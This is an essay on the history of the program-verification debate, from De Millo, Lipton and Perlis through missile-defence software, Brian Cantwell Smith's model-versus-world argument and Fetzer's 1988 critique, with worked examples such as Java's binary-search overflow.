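Richard Hill, who had spent ten years working on statistical and econometric software, worried more about mistaken specifications, which machine checking does not address. He could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have been useful, and he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. In his experience, adequate testing could always find serious coding errors, which were typically easy to fix. But when the specification was wrong, users quickly complained that the program did not do what they needed, and programmers often had to rewrite much of the system.

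Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent on average 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. They spent 60 per cent of that time on improvements for users, better documentation and faster code, and only 17 per cent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Fixing coding errors in existing programs therefore took about 8 per cent of all staff hours. This figure supports Hill's view of his own industry, but it leaves out debugging before delivery, which Hoare had said often took up much of a project. Staff hours also do not measure the harm an error can do, for example in an aircraft.

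Joshua Turner went further, arguing that the machine-readable specification a verifier needs is itself a program, about as long as the program being verified and just as likely to contain errors. The verifier could show only that the two agreed. De Millo and colleagues used his argument to say that a proof gains little if writing specifications is as error-prone as programming. If specifications are less error-prone and a computer can execute them, they asked, why write the program at all?

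*On the Proof of Correctness of a Calendar Program* (Lamport, 1979), published a month earlier, gives an example that answers this. Matthew Geller had written a program to count the days between two dates in the same year, and had warned that a formal specification of it could easily be wrong by a day or two. Lamport's specification numbers the days, with 15 October 1582, when the Gregorian calendar began, as day 1. It then gives rules for finding each day's date from the date before. 31 December is followed by 1 January of the next year, the last day of any other month by the first of the next month, and any other day by the next day of the same month. Another rule gives the length of each month, including February in leap years. If the two dates are days n₁ and n₂, with n₁ ≤ n₂, the program must return n₂ − n₁.

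As a shortcut, the program subtracts the first date's day of the month from the second's, then adds the lengths of the months from the first date's month up to, but not including, the second's. From 20 January to 10 March 1979 this gives 10 − 20 + 31 + 28 = 49 days. A reader may not see at once that this formula is right, but can easily check that the specification describes the calendar, and the proof shows that the formula always agrees with the specification. The program is useful because a computer using the specification directly would have to work backwards from each date to its day number, which Lamport called impractical.

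Lamport argued that only users know what they want, so only they can judge a specification, and only if they understand it. Whether users can understand the specification is the right test, and Turner's comparison of lengths misses the point because a specification can be as long as the program and still be much easier to check. But people had agreed on the rules of the calendar long before anyone programmed them, which is not true of a railway's pay scales. Lamport believed that specifications of more complicated programs could also be easier to understand than the programs. He offered one other example and acknowledged that "much work remains to be done".

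The defenders of verification did not claim to have solved this problem. Maurer wrote that most people in the field, himself included, had long treated correctness as wholly formal, but that this view had been obsolete for at least two years. He now expected a verified program to contain mistakes like those of workers who follow every rule to the letter, such as sending out a cheque for $0.00 because no rule forbids it. Dijkstra attacked the 1977 paper's statement that the step from specification to program must remain informal, and pointed out that people had derived programs formally from specifications. Formal derivation does not help with the earlier step, from what people want to the specification, which Dijkstra did not address.

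### Whether a proof was worth having

Lamport's letter proposed that programmers should have to convince readers that their programs are correct, as mathematicians have to convince one another about theorems. This was more modest than verifying large systems, and it called for the "frail, human standards" of mathematics rather than formal proof. The issue of *Communications* that carried the 1979 paper also printed the magazine's rules for submitting algorithms, meaning programs for publication. The rules covered the dialect of Fortran, indentation and comments, but did not require any argument that the program worked. Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs with geometers before Euclid, who could only try out a theorem on some diagrams.

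In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had written it as a plea to change these rules, and that the editors had published it as a rebuttal. He thought the paper had made "some excellent observations" but presented a false choice between sensible engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters advocated, though he conceded that there had been quite a few of them. His 1979 proposal to ask for proofs of published algorithms fit neither option. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that he had confused algorithms with programs, but this does not refute the proposal. They agreed that people read and discuss proofs of algorithms, so they had no obvious reason to oppose asking for such proofs in a magazine that published algorithms.

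Ladkin (2019) recalled in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that some years later Lamport was arguing that mathematicians' own standards were too low, because they do not always check their proofs well. Ladkin agreed with De Millo and colleagues that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but did not think this mattered much.

The strongest part of the response was its demand for evidence. De Millo and colleagues wrote that if verifiers now claimed that an imperfect proof could still raise confidence, verifiers had to justify the claim. De Millo and colleagues knew of no objective evidence that verification was as effective as even ad hoc testing, only testimonials from verifiers. Dijkstra, for example, had called the paper's opening sentence "obviously wrong" because "we all know of cases" in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a piece of software,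 without naming one. But De Millo and colleagues had no measurements showing that verification was less effective than testing, so the lack of evidence on both sides does not support their prediction that verification was bound to fail. They also insisted that the only possible virtue of program proving was the hope of perfection. Dijkstra had already objected that they confused a love of perfection with a claim to have achieved it.

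Maurer answered the argument about changed programs more successfully. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. When a programmer changes one part carefully, the other parts keep their preconditions and postconditions, so their proofs remain valid. He admitted that this was less certain for some language features, such as passing one procedure to another as a parameter. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis simply repeated that programs lack the continuity that would make scaling up sensible. Maurer's argument was stronger in principle, but he had no large system to support it.

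Maurer offered, for about $10,000, to prove correct a two-page Cobol program that wrote cheques, if someone explained to him informally how it worked and did not hold him responsible for errors in the Cobol manuals. He wrote that verification of such programs had gone from "impossible to being merely hideously expensive", and he agreed that his offer was not cost-effective.

Neither Dijkstra nor any of the letter writers answered the warning that designers who trust a proof will remove their safeguards. Maurer came closest when he remarked that a verifier should not just print "VERIFIED", but also list its assumptions and what the program would do if they held.

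## Missile defence and the limits of models, 1983 to 1987

Maurer had offered to verify a cheque-writing program for about $10,000. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox and in Stanford's philosophy department, wrote in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification over the previous ten years. He added that General Electric had started verification projects too, because one serious bug in a computer-controlled washing machine could destroy its profit margin. The Defense Department wanted computers that kept information secret and, after 1983, software that could direct a defence against nuclear missiles. People outside universities now had reason to care if "proved correct" meant less than it seemed to.

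### Verified security

The US military began to worry about computer security in the 1960s, when time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). A single computer could hold secret files and also serve people who had no clearance to read them. Testing was poor protection, because a spy would look for a route the testers had missed. Researchers proposed putting every decision about access into a small part of the operating system, the security kernel, and stating mathematically what it had to enforce. In the best-known model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, a user cannot read a file above his clearance, and a program acting for him cannot copy secret information into a less secret file.

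In August 1983 the National Computer Security Center published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The Defense Department adopted them as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. A system in the highest class, A1, needed no more security features than one in the class below, but its developers had to supply better evidence. They had to write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the top level of the design, and use formal verification to show that the two agreed. They could then argue informally that the code matched the specification, so a system could earn the rating without a proof of its code. The rating gave companies a reason to buy verification tools, and in 1989 the Center issued *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* for the vendors who built them.

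### The software for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", studied sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground. Software would have to detect an attack, predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had worked. People would have little time to intervene, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and the last chance to hit a falling warhead may last as little as 40 seconds, according to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A Pentagon study had estimated that the programs would need at least ten million lines of code, whereas Smith thought verifiers could handle several hundred.

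The Eastport group advised the Pentagon on computing for missile defence. It began with nine scientists, whom the Pentagon offered $1,000 a day, according to Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). David Parnas, who had written about the social process argument in 1978, resigned from the group on 28 June 1985. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons research in general. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted the essays that December as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The same month, he told a Congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, according to Gordon's *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985).

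Parnas first blamed software's unreliability on the discontinuity that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had described. Because of this discontinuity, engineers cannot test a program at a few settings and infer how it behaves at the settings in between. Computer circuits are discontinuous too, but they consist largely of copies of small parts that engineers can test exhaustively.

People nevertheless rely on software, because programmers correct it by trial and error. They release a program once new errors turn up rarely enough, and keep fixing it afterwards. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Programmers could not correct a missile defence this way, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions and the war would end before anyone could fix a mistake.

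The programmers would also have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. They could not know which of their own sensors, computers and communication links would survive. Parnas thought that software written on such assumptions was likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors".

In one essay, Parnas asked whether verification could help. Every proof he had seen was for a program well under 500 lines long that did an easily defined mathematical task. The only techniques for verifying programs with several processes sharing one memory were awkward. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer when hardware failed, and it made "extremely unrealistic assumptions". He repeated De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's point that long proofs that only their author has read are unreliable. But even with better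 tools, he wrote, there was no specification to prove anything against, and if somebody wrote one it might be wrong or incomplete.

Better tools could answer the objections about size, shared memory and unread proofs, but they could not supply facts about an enemy's future choices. At a debate at MIT that year, Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the size of the software, as Bowyer recounts in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002).

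### The defenders' reply

The rest of the panel concluded that engineers could, in the next several years, develop the technology needed for the software. They expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write the "10 million lines of error-free code" that people kept mentioning, and they wanted a system that would work despite some errors. They recommended proofs only for a few critical pieces, such as the code that releases weapons, and thought it more important to keep those pieces simple. Richard Lipton, who had helped write the 1979 attack on verification, was on the panel, and its advice resembles the engineering that he and his co-authors had preferred to proof.

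The panel's main proposal was to divide the defence into loosely connected battle groups. It estimated that tight coordination, such as stopping two weapons from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent and make the software much harder to test. If the groups hardly depended on each other, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform. The panel compared this with offensive missiles. Nobody had ever fired the whole arsenal, but if one type of missile hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners assumed that about the same proportion would hit their targets in a war.

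This inference holds only if the groups fail independently. Suppose there are ten groups, each with a one in five chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If they all run software with the same mistaken assumption about decoys, that chance could be as high as one in five. The panel saw this danger and recommended using different designs at several levels of the system. It also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same errors. But using different designs does not prevent failures caused by a fact that none of the designers knows.

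Bowyer sums up the MIT debate by having Parnas say "We can't test it" and Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, reply "We can build it". That is a little unfair to the panel, whose report discusses testing at length. The two sides also judged the software by different standards, and it could fail Parnas's while meeting the panel's. Parnas judged it by Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which requires extremely high confidence that it would work the first time. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed.

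John McCarthy put more faith in verification. In *Computing for SDI*, a set of drafts from July 1985, he wrote that "no law of computer science" prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. He cited AT&T's telephone-switching software, which was supposedly about as long as the missile-defence programs and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. But AT&T knew far more about telephone calls than the Pentagon knew about a Soviet attack, and it could repair its software after the first fault. McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled the project out, but Parnas had not claimed that one did. McCarthy also noted that verifying the programs would require a simulated environment, which would itself be a program. A proof would then show how the defence behaved in the simulation, but people would still have to check whether the simulation resembled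 a war.

### The moon over Greenland

Smith's paper was about this gap. He prepared it for a congress of physicians against nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. He began with the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar was picking up a reflection from the risen moon. The officers who conferred did not believe the warning, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

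Smith took the story from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, which relied on newspaper reports from December 1960, about two months after the event. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, gives the same date, place and cause. He adds that a Canadian air marshal was in command and took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. Neither cites an official record, and both were arguing against automated launch decisions. Neither account describes a computer about to fire missiles by itself. The accounts agree on the outline, but what the officers said and how close they came to responding are less certain.

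### Smith's argument

According to Smith, the designer of a computer system starts with a model of the relevant part of the world, and that model has to leave things out. A model for a program that gives patients drugs might include their weight but not their taste in music. The program then acts on the world itself, including whatever the model omitted. Smith mentioned traffic lights that failed to detect bicycles because the bicycles contained too little metal, and lights that changed when a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction.

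The program and its specification both describe things in terms of the model. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that the two descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency", and thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral". Logicians have a mathematical theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

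The moonrise illustrates the difference. Suppose the specification had required the computer to raise the alarm whenever strong echoes appeared above the horizon and no known aircraft or satellite explained them. A verifier could have proved that the program did this for every possible set of radar signals. On 5 October the program would still have reported an attack, as its specification required. Smith thought the real program had likewise done nothing wrong in terms of its model. He cited no specification for the 1960 system, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one if the designers had not thought of lunar echoes.

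De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already pointed out that people can fail to write down what they want. In one of Smith's examples, a program that must find two numbers whose product is 14 answers 1 and 14. The programmer already knew he wanted 2 and 7 and only had to specify that.

In the moonrise case, people knew they wanted a warning of missiles and nothing else, but they did not know that the radar could detect the moon. Lamport had argued that users can judge a specification if they understand it, but a general could have understood every line of this one without noticing that it left out the moon.

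Smith's other example, a refrigerator, suggests why more care would not fully solve the problem. A buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power limit of 200 watts, a cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet this specification, and so could a machine that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would fail it if the owner unplugged the refrigerator or put a working toaster inside. To exclude such cases, the buyer would also have to describe how people use refrigerators, and that description would have gaps too.

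Simulations have the same limitation as proofs, because programmers build them from models too. Smith's argument therefore counts equally against trusting a system because it passed simulated tests. He concluded that experience in the real setting was indispensable and that a proof was "at best added insurance". He accepted that attempts at proof were useful, since they force people to state their model explicitly and often uncover mistakes.

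He also noticed a problem with taking people out of a system. The officers in 1960 took into account that Khrushchev was in New York, a fact that no radar model contained. Verifiers can prove little about human behaviour, so designers who want a proof have a reason to exclude such judgement. The warning that belief in proofs leads people to remove safeguards applies here to human judgement, which had already worked as a safeguard in 1960.

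### Why better hardware would not help

Smith's argument is easy to confuse with the complaint that computers break down. He mentioned two later American false alarms that help to show the difference.

| False alarm | Cause | Would fault-free hardware have prevented it? | Would a proof of the program have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | The designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon | No | Only if the specification had mentioned such echoes |
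| Random missile counts | A faulty chip put random digits into the number of missiles sighted | Yes | No, unless the proof covered faulty chips |
| Training tape | An operator mounted a tape of a simulated attack on a computer that then went into live service | No | Only if the specification had required the program to recognise training data |

Engineers can reduce the risk from faulty chips with spare components and regular tests. But a machine that never broke down would still have reported the moon as missiles, and three machines voting on the answer would all have given the same one. Smith's argument therefore differs from the one James Fetzer made in 1988, that mathematics cannot establish how a physical machine will behave. Smith's objection would remain even if someone could prove that the machine would execute its program perfectly. The logician Jon Barwise drew on this objection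 when he entered the later dispute.

### Ladkin's reply

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought Smith had claimed too much. In *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996), he argued that some systems need no model in Smith's sense. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that imperfectly resembles a real aircraft. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl learns an exact truth about them, and the number five is not an imperfect copy of the oranges. Similarly, the specification of a program that computes greatest common divisors is about numbers, so there is no gap between model and world. Smith had said almost the same about mathematics, so the disagreement is smaller than Ladkin's tone suggests.

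Ladkin also adapted an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley used against John Locke. If people could know only their models, they could never tell whether a model resembled the world. Anyone who can make that comparison must have some access to the world itself, and in some cases could describe it directly in the specification. A description can also leave things out without being false. For example, "My jacket is red" is true even if the speaker does not mention its size.

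This is right about jackets, but a warning system has to classify every echo it receives. If its designers leave the moon out of their description, the program will still classify the moon's echo as a threat or not a threat, so the omission becomes a mistaken rule. Direct access to the world would not have prevented this, because the designers could see the moon and still did not think of it.

Ladkin's treatment of hardware and people is more useful. Suppose a verifier has proved that a program satisfies condition P. The specification for the whole system can then say "either the hardware has failed or P". If P is false, the owners should call a hardware engineer, because the programmers can't fix the fault. For systems that involve people, the specification can say that the system will behave as required if the operators follow their instructions. The proof can be rigorous even though the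 operators may not follow them.

Ladkin wrote that no similar device works for mistaken requirements, which he regarded as the logical weak point. He accepted that for missile warning and drug delivery, nobody can establish exactly whether a system's function matches its users' intentions. His reply therefore refutes a general claim that verification can never show that a system does what people intend, but it does not answer Smith's objection for the systems that worried Smith most.

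Verifiers can still state an assumption about the world openly, as McCarthy wanted to do with pilots and aircraft. The theorem for Thule might have begun, "If every strong echo comes from a missile, an aircraft or a satellite". The proof could not have shown that this assumption was false, but with the assumption written down, an astronomer might well have objected that the moon also returns strong echoes.

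## Fetzer's argument that programs cannot be verified, 1988

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a physical computer will behave. Smith's objection, by contrast, would stand even if computers never broke down. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Fetzer wrote that it is "not even a theoretical possibility" for verification to succeed as a "generally applicable and completely reliable method" of guaranteeing how programs perform. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, writing in the same journal in 1979, had complained mainly that program proofs were long and dull, which better tools might fix. Fetzer thought that even a short, interesting and flawless proof could not give the guarantee, because mathematical proofs are about abstract things and a computer is a physical object.

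### The steps of the argument

1. Program verifiers aim to guarantee how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things. An algorithm, such as division by repeated subtraction, is abstract, so people can prove it correct.
3. A program is a causal model of an algorithm. When it runs, it makes a physical machine do things.
4. People can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
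5. Therefore no proof can guarantee a program's performance.

Fetzer accused verifiers of equivocating by proving something about an algorithm and then speaking of "the program", which led listeners to think the result was about the machine. In a reply to critics, Fetzer called computers "complex causal systems" whose behaviour people can know only with "the uncertainty that attends empirical knowledge" (quoted in Barwise, 1989, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*).

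The conclusion follows if "guarantee" means certainty, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to. Many critics rejected the premise about verifiers' aims. Ardis, Basili and colleagues complained in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer was wrong to take an absolute guarantee as the goal. Fetzer answered in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), posted to an internet discussion group, that he had criticised Hoare's position and not the whole field.

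Hoare had given Fetzer some reason for his criticism. In 1986 he wrote that "computers are mathematical machines" and that "computer programs are mathematical expressions", which, taken literally, rules out the possibility that a machine could malfunction. But in 1969 Hoare had written that confidence in a verified program was limited by the reliability of the electronics, which is the same exception Fetzer insisted on.

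Specialists also knew the point already, though people who bought verified systems may not have. Charlie Martin of Duke University, arguing with Fetzer in the 1990 exchange, quoted a 1982 textbook on verification by Berg and colleagues. They wrote that there is no "bottom line" at which anyone can show that running a program will certainly have the desired effect.

### Absolute and relative verification

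Fetzer distinguished two kinds of verification by their premises. An absolute verification starts only from axioms that are true by definition, so its conclusion is as certain as anything in mathematics. A relative verification also uses at least one premise about the physical world, and its conclusion is no more certain than that premise.

The division program illustrates both. A mathematician can define an imaginary machine whose addition, subtraction and comparison obey the rules of arithmetic. Given 17 and 5, the program must halt on this machine with quotient 3 and remainder 2. A proof of this is an absolute verification, because the machine has only the properties in its definition and so cannot malfunction.

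Now suppose someone wants to know what the laptop on his desk will do. He can argue like this:

- Any machine that obeys those rules will finish with 3 and 2.
- This laptop obeys those rules.
- So this laptop will finish with 3 and 2.

The reasoning is valid, but "This laptop obeys those rules" is a claim about a particular physical machine. He could support it by testing the laptop or by proving that its processor's design is correct. But the proof would also need the premise that the factory built this processor according to the design. However many such proofs he adds, he will still need some premise about the physical world.

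This distinction is sound, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty. An engineer needs to know whether a relative verification rests on a premise that fails once in a million years or one that fails once a week.

### What counts as a proof

Fetzer agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that verification could not deliver what its advocates promised, but he rejected their account of proof as a social process. According to Barwise, Fetzer defined a proof of a theorem as a sequence of formulas that ends with the theorem, in which each formula is either given or follows from earlier ones by specified rules. Whether a sequence meets this definition does not depend on who has read it. Fetzer regarded most of what mathematicians publish as "proof sketches", and thought the social process helps them decide which sketches correspond to real proofs.

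On this definition, it does not matter in principle that nobody wants to read program proofs, since a machine could check that they follow the rules. Fetzer was closer to the verifiers on this point than to the critics of 1979. His own objection is harder to answer than theirs, because it still applies when a machine has checked every step.

Barwise replied that the sequence of formulas is only a mathematical model of proof. Mathematicians had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians devised it, and different logic textbooks define different formal systems, which cannot all be the real notion of proof. He called confusing a model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thought Fetzer had avoided it about computers but committed it about proofs. This is a fair criticism of Fetzer's account of mathematics, but it does not weaken his conclusion about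 computers, because an informal proof about an imaginary machine needs the same extra premise before it applies to a laptop.

Fetzer's argument also raises a problem for absolute verification. Even if a proof is certain in itself, people's belief that they have found one always rests partly on experience, because a proof checker runs on a physical machine and a person who checks a proof by hand can misread a line.

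### Text or running process

Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, argues that Fetzer confused programs with code. Hähnle uses "program" for a mathematical object with a precise meaning and "code" for what a machine executes. He agrees that nobody can formally verify code, because its behaviour depends on the processor, the memory, the connections and ultimately on radiation and quantum effects, but he thinks Fetzer was wrong to infer that nobody can verify programs. Barwise had drawn a similar distinction between a program as a type, such as Hoare's division program, and an instance of it, such as the pattern of charges that stores it in one laptop's memory.

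On his website *Dijkstra's Cry*, Edgar Daylight defends Fetzer with the same kind of distinction. He argues that people can prove a mathematical property of a mathematical model of a program, but never of the computer program itself.

| | What people can prove things about | What runs on a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fetzer | Algorithm | Program |
| Barwise | Program as type | Program as instance |
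| Hähnle | Program | Code |
| Daylight | Mathematical program | Computer program |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Fetzer used "program" to mean roughly what Hähnle calls code, and both say that proof alone cannot verify it. But programmers write, publish and correct programs as texts, and many readers would have taken "programs cannot be verified" as a claim about texts. Fetzer accused verifiers of equivocating, but his own use of "program" invited the same confusion.

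His word "algorithm" also specifies less than Hähnle's "program". An algorithm usually leaves open how large a number the machine can hold, whereas the definition of Java fixes the range for every Java program. Because of that difference, a fault once went unnoticed in a program that many people believed they had proved correct.

### Binary search

Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by examining the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. The program numbers the items from 0 and uses two positions, low and high, to mark the ends of the part it still has to search. On each pass it calculates a midpoint, rounding down:

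```
mid := (low + high) / 2
```

If the item at mid is too small, low becomes mid + 1. If the item is too large, high becomes mid − 1. The program stops when it finds the value or when low exceeds high. The loop invariant is that if the value is in the list, its position is between low and high.

The proof also has to show that mid always falls between low and high. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high. Half the sum is therefore between low and high, and rounding it down to get mid cannot take it below low, because low is a whole number. The program therefore examines an item in the remaining part of the list. Each pass discards at least that item, so the search ends.

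This proof is correct for the unbounded whole numbers of mathematics. Java's ordinary whole numbers occupy 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. When a sum is too large, it wraps round, which in effect subtracts 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, the two kinds of arithmetic give these results:

| | Unbounded whole numbers | 32-bit whole numbers |
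|---|---|---|
| low + high | 3,500,000,000 | −794,967,296 |
| mid | 1,750,000,000 | −397,483,648 |

No item has a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error.

Barwise had recommended chapter 4 of Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* as a simple introduction to verification. That chapter develops a binary search, with an argument that it is correct, and the search calculates the midpoint in this way. Joshua Bloch used the same formula in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library. In June 2006 Bloch announced on Google's research blog that both versions were faulty. The library version had caused a user's program to fail about nine years after Bloch wrote it, and the user had reported the fault to Sun, the company behind Java. The sum can overflow only if the list has more than 2^30 items (about 1.07 billion), and few programmers in the 1990s searched lists of that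 size.

One repair is to calculate the midpoint differently:

```
mid := low + (high − low) / 2
```

In the example this gives 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 = 1,750,000,000. A verifier can prove that the new formula is safe in 32-bit arithmetic. During a pass, low is never negative and never exceeds high, so high − low is at most high, and adding half of it to low gives at most high. The program's other sum, mid + 1, is at most the length of the list, which Java limits to 2,147,483,647.

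Fetzer could use this case as evidence, since the proof was valid, the program failed, and people found out through experience. But anyone could have deduced the fault from the program's text and Java's definition, which specifies how whole numbers wrap round. A proof attempted with 32-bit numbers would have failed at the step from low ≤ high to low ≤ mid. The case supports both Fetzer's warning about premises and Hoare's claim that people can learn a great deal about a program by deduction.

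Hähnle reports that wraparound arithmetic is hard to specify and even harder to verify, so most verification tools let users treat whole numbers as unbounded, although this is generally incorrect. A user who chose that option could still get a machine-checked proof of the faulty search.

The repaired search still depends on other assumptions. The list must be sorted, and no other process may change it during the search. The compiler must translate the program correctly, and the memory must return what the program stored. Verifiers could prove that the sorting program and the compiler are correct, but radiation might still flip a bit in the variable mid. If the memory has circuits that correct single flipped bits, verifiers could prove that the circuits work as designed, but they would then have to assume that two bits never flip together. Fetzer was right that verifiers cannot eliminate every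 assumption, although they can replace false ones with true ones and doubtful ones with safer ones.

### Bridges, orbits and programs

If Fetzer's argument rules out guarantees for programs, it also rules them out for bridges and the orbits of satellites. Barwise concluded that verification should count as applied mathematics, and that whatever justifies applied mathematics elsewhere also justifies verification. Paulson (2025) similarly points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Newton's laws cannot explain the behaviour of an electron or a black hole, but are accurate enough to land someone on the moon.

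Fetzer could accept all this, since he wrote in 1990 that he had consistently allowed verification to exist as a branch of applied mathematics. His position is then consistent but much less dramatic, because it gives a proof about a program the same standing as an engineer's calculation about a bridge.

It also undermines the practical conclusion that alarmed his critics. Three verification researchers had summarised him as saying that there was little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability. Fetzer called their summary reasonable, as long as guaranteeing performance was understood to be the verifiers' own aim. But this conclusion does not follow from the lack of a guarantee, because a method that removes most of a program's faults may be well worth the effort, just as a bridge-builder's calculations are.

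Barwise thought that program proofs compared well with other applied mathematics. He judged the models used in program proofs to be "in above average shape" because people design computers and understand how they work. Hähnle adds that software tools automatically turn a program's text into running code, with very few errors.

Inaccurate premises are a more serious problem for programs, however. Barwise explained that slightly inaccurate axioms still lead to nearly correct conclusions if the world is "continuous enough". That lets engineers cover small mistakes with a safety margin, but programs are discontinuous, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had pointed out. In the binary search, unbounded and 32-bit arithmetic agree exactly for every sum up to 2,147,483,647, but at the next whole number they differ by more than four billion. A verifier cannot cover such an error with a margin and has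 to check that the premises are exactly right for every input the program may receive.

### A specification that nothing can violate

Ladkin claimed in 2019 that he could refute Fetzer in a few lines. His argument uses a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", such as "the program halts or it does not halt". Every run of every program satisfies this specification, even if the hardware fails. A one-step proof therefore shows that a real program on real hardware is correct, without any premise about the hardware. Ladkin concluded that verification is possible in at least some cases, and that Fetzer's argument fails because it leaves out specifications.

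Ladkin's example refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. Fetzer could answer that he denied only that verification could be a "generally applicable" method, so a single exception does not refute him. He could add that the proof guarantees nothing about performance, because the specification does not exclude any behaviour. He would then have to restate his thesis as a more careful claim, which Ladkin's example does not refute: without a premise about the physical world, no proof can show that a machine will not do something it is physically able to do.

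A specification that allows for broken hardware is a more serious challenge to Fetzer's argument. It requires that either the hardware has failed or the program satisfies some condition P. If any departure from the rules of the programming language counts as a hardware failure, a verifier can prove this statement without assuming that the hardware works. The proof still takes all the work of showing that the program satisfies P when the hardware does work, so the statement is not trivial.

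Fetzer's reaction to a similar statement suggests how he would have replied. The verification researcher J Strother Moore had written that in a verified system, "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer remarked sarcastically that this would be welcome news to sports car manufacturers and cruise missile commanders, and said that someone still had to show that the model described the physical world adequately. He was right, but he undervalued Moore's result. A sound proof rules out the program as a cause of any failure to meet the specification, leaving only the gates.

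### Who would give up testing?

According to Paulson, Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who claims that verification lets people abandon testing. Paulson's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers have verified but still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it offers programmers the functions they expect.

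Fetzer could reply that at least one prominent advocate had made the claim. Martin, who was arguing against Fetzer, cited an essay in which Hoare said that tests are unnecessary once someone has proved a program correct. Martin called this "folly". Fetzer could also say that Paulson defines the target too narrowly. A company that tests its product thoroughly would still make the mistake Fetzer described if it told customers that a proof had made failure impossible.

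Fetzer's argument gives no reason to prefer tests to proofs. A few runs of a program are a poor guide to the rest, although Paulson notes that testing looks like the perfect response to Fetzer because it is a way of learning from experience. After a short drive, a motorist can predict how a car will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Java's binary search, for example, could work on every list of a billion items and fail on a slightly longer one.

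## The dispute in Communications of the ACM, 1989 to 1990

Ten verification researchers answered Fetzer in a letter published in *Communications* in March 1989. The signers included Donald Good of the company Computational Logic, David Gries of Cornell, and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine. In the letter, titled *Editorial Process Verification*, they called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of failing in their duty to the public by printing it.

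The ten said that Fetzer had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee. He had also written that programs in assembly language, a readable notation for a machine's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. They called this untrue and pointed to existing work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. They also thought his argument was too broad, because it would apply to any research that studies programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science. They feared that his "pretentious and ponderous style" might persuade readers who did not know the field.

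At least one reader drew a stronger conclusion than Fetzer had argued for. In *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct*, Stevenson (1990) asked an internet discussion group for people's real reasons. Joshua Levy answered that it was doubtful whether anyone could write a program that proves programs correct, and cited Fetzer's article. Fetzer's argument was about certainty and physical machines, and it did not show that building a verification tool was impossible.

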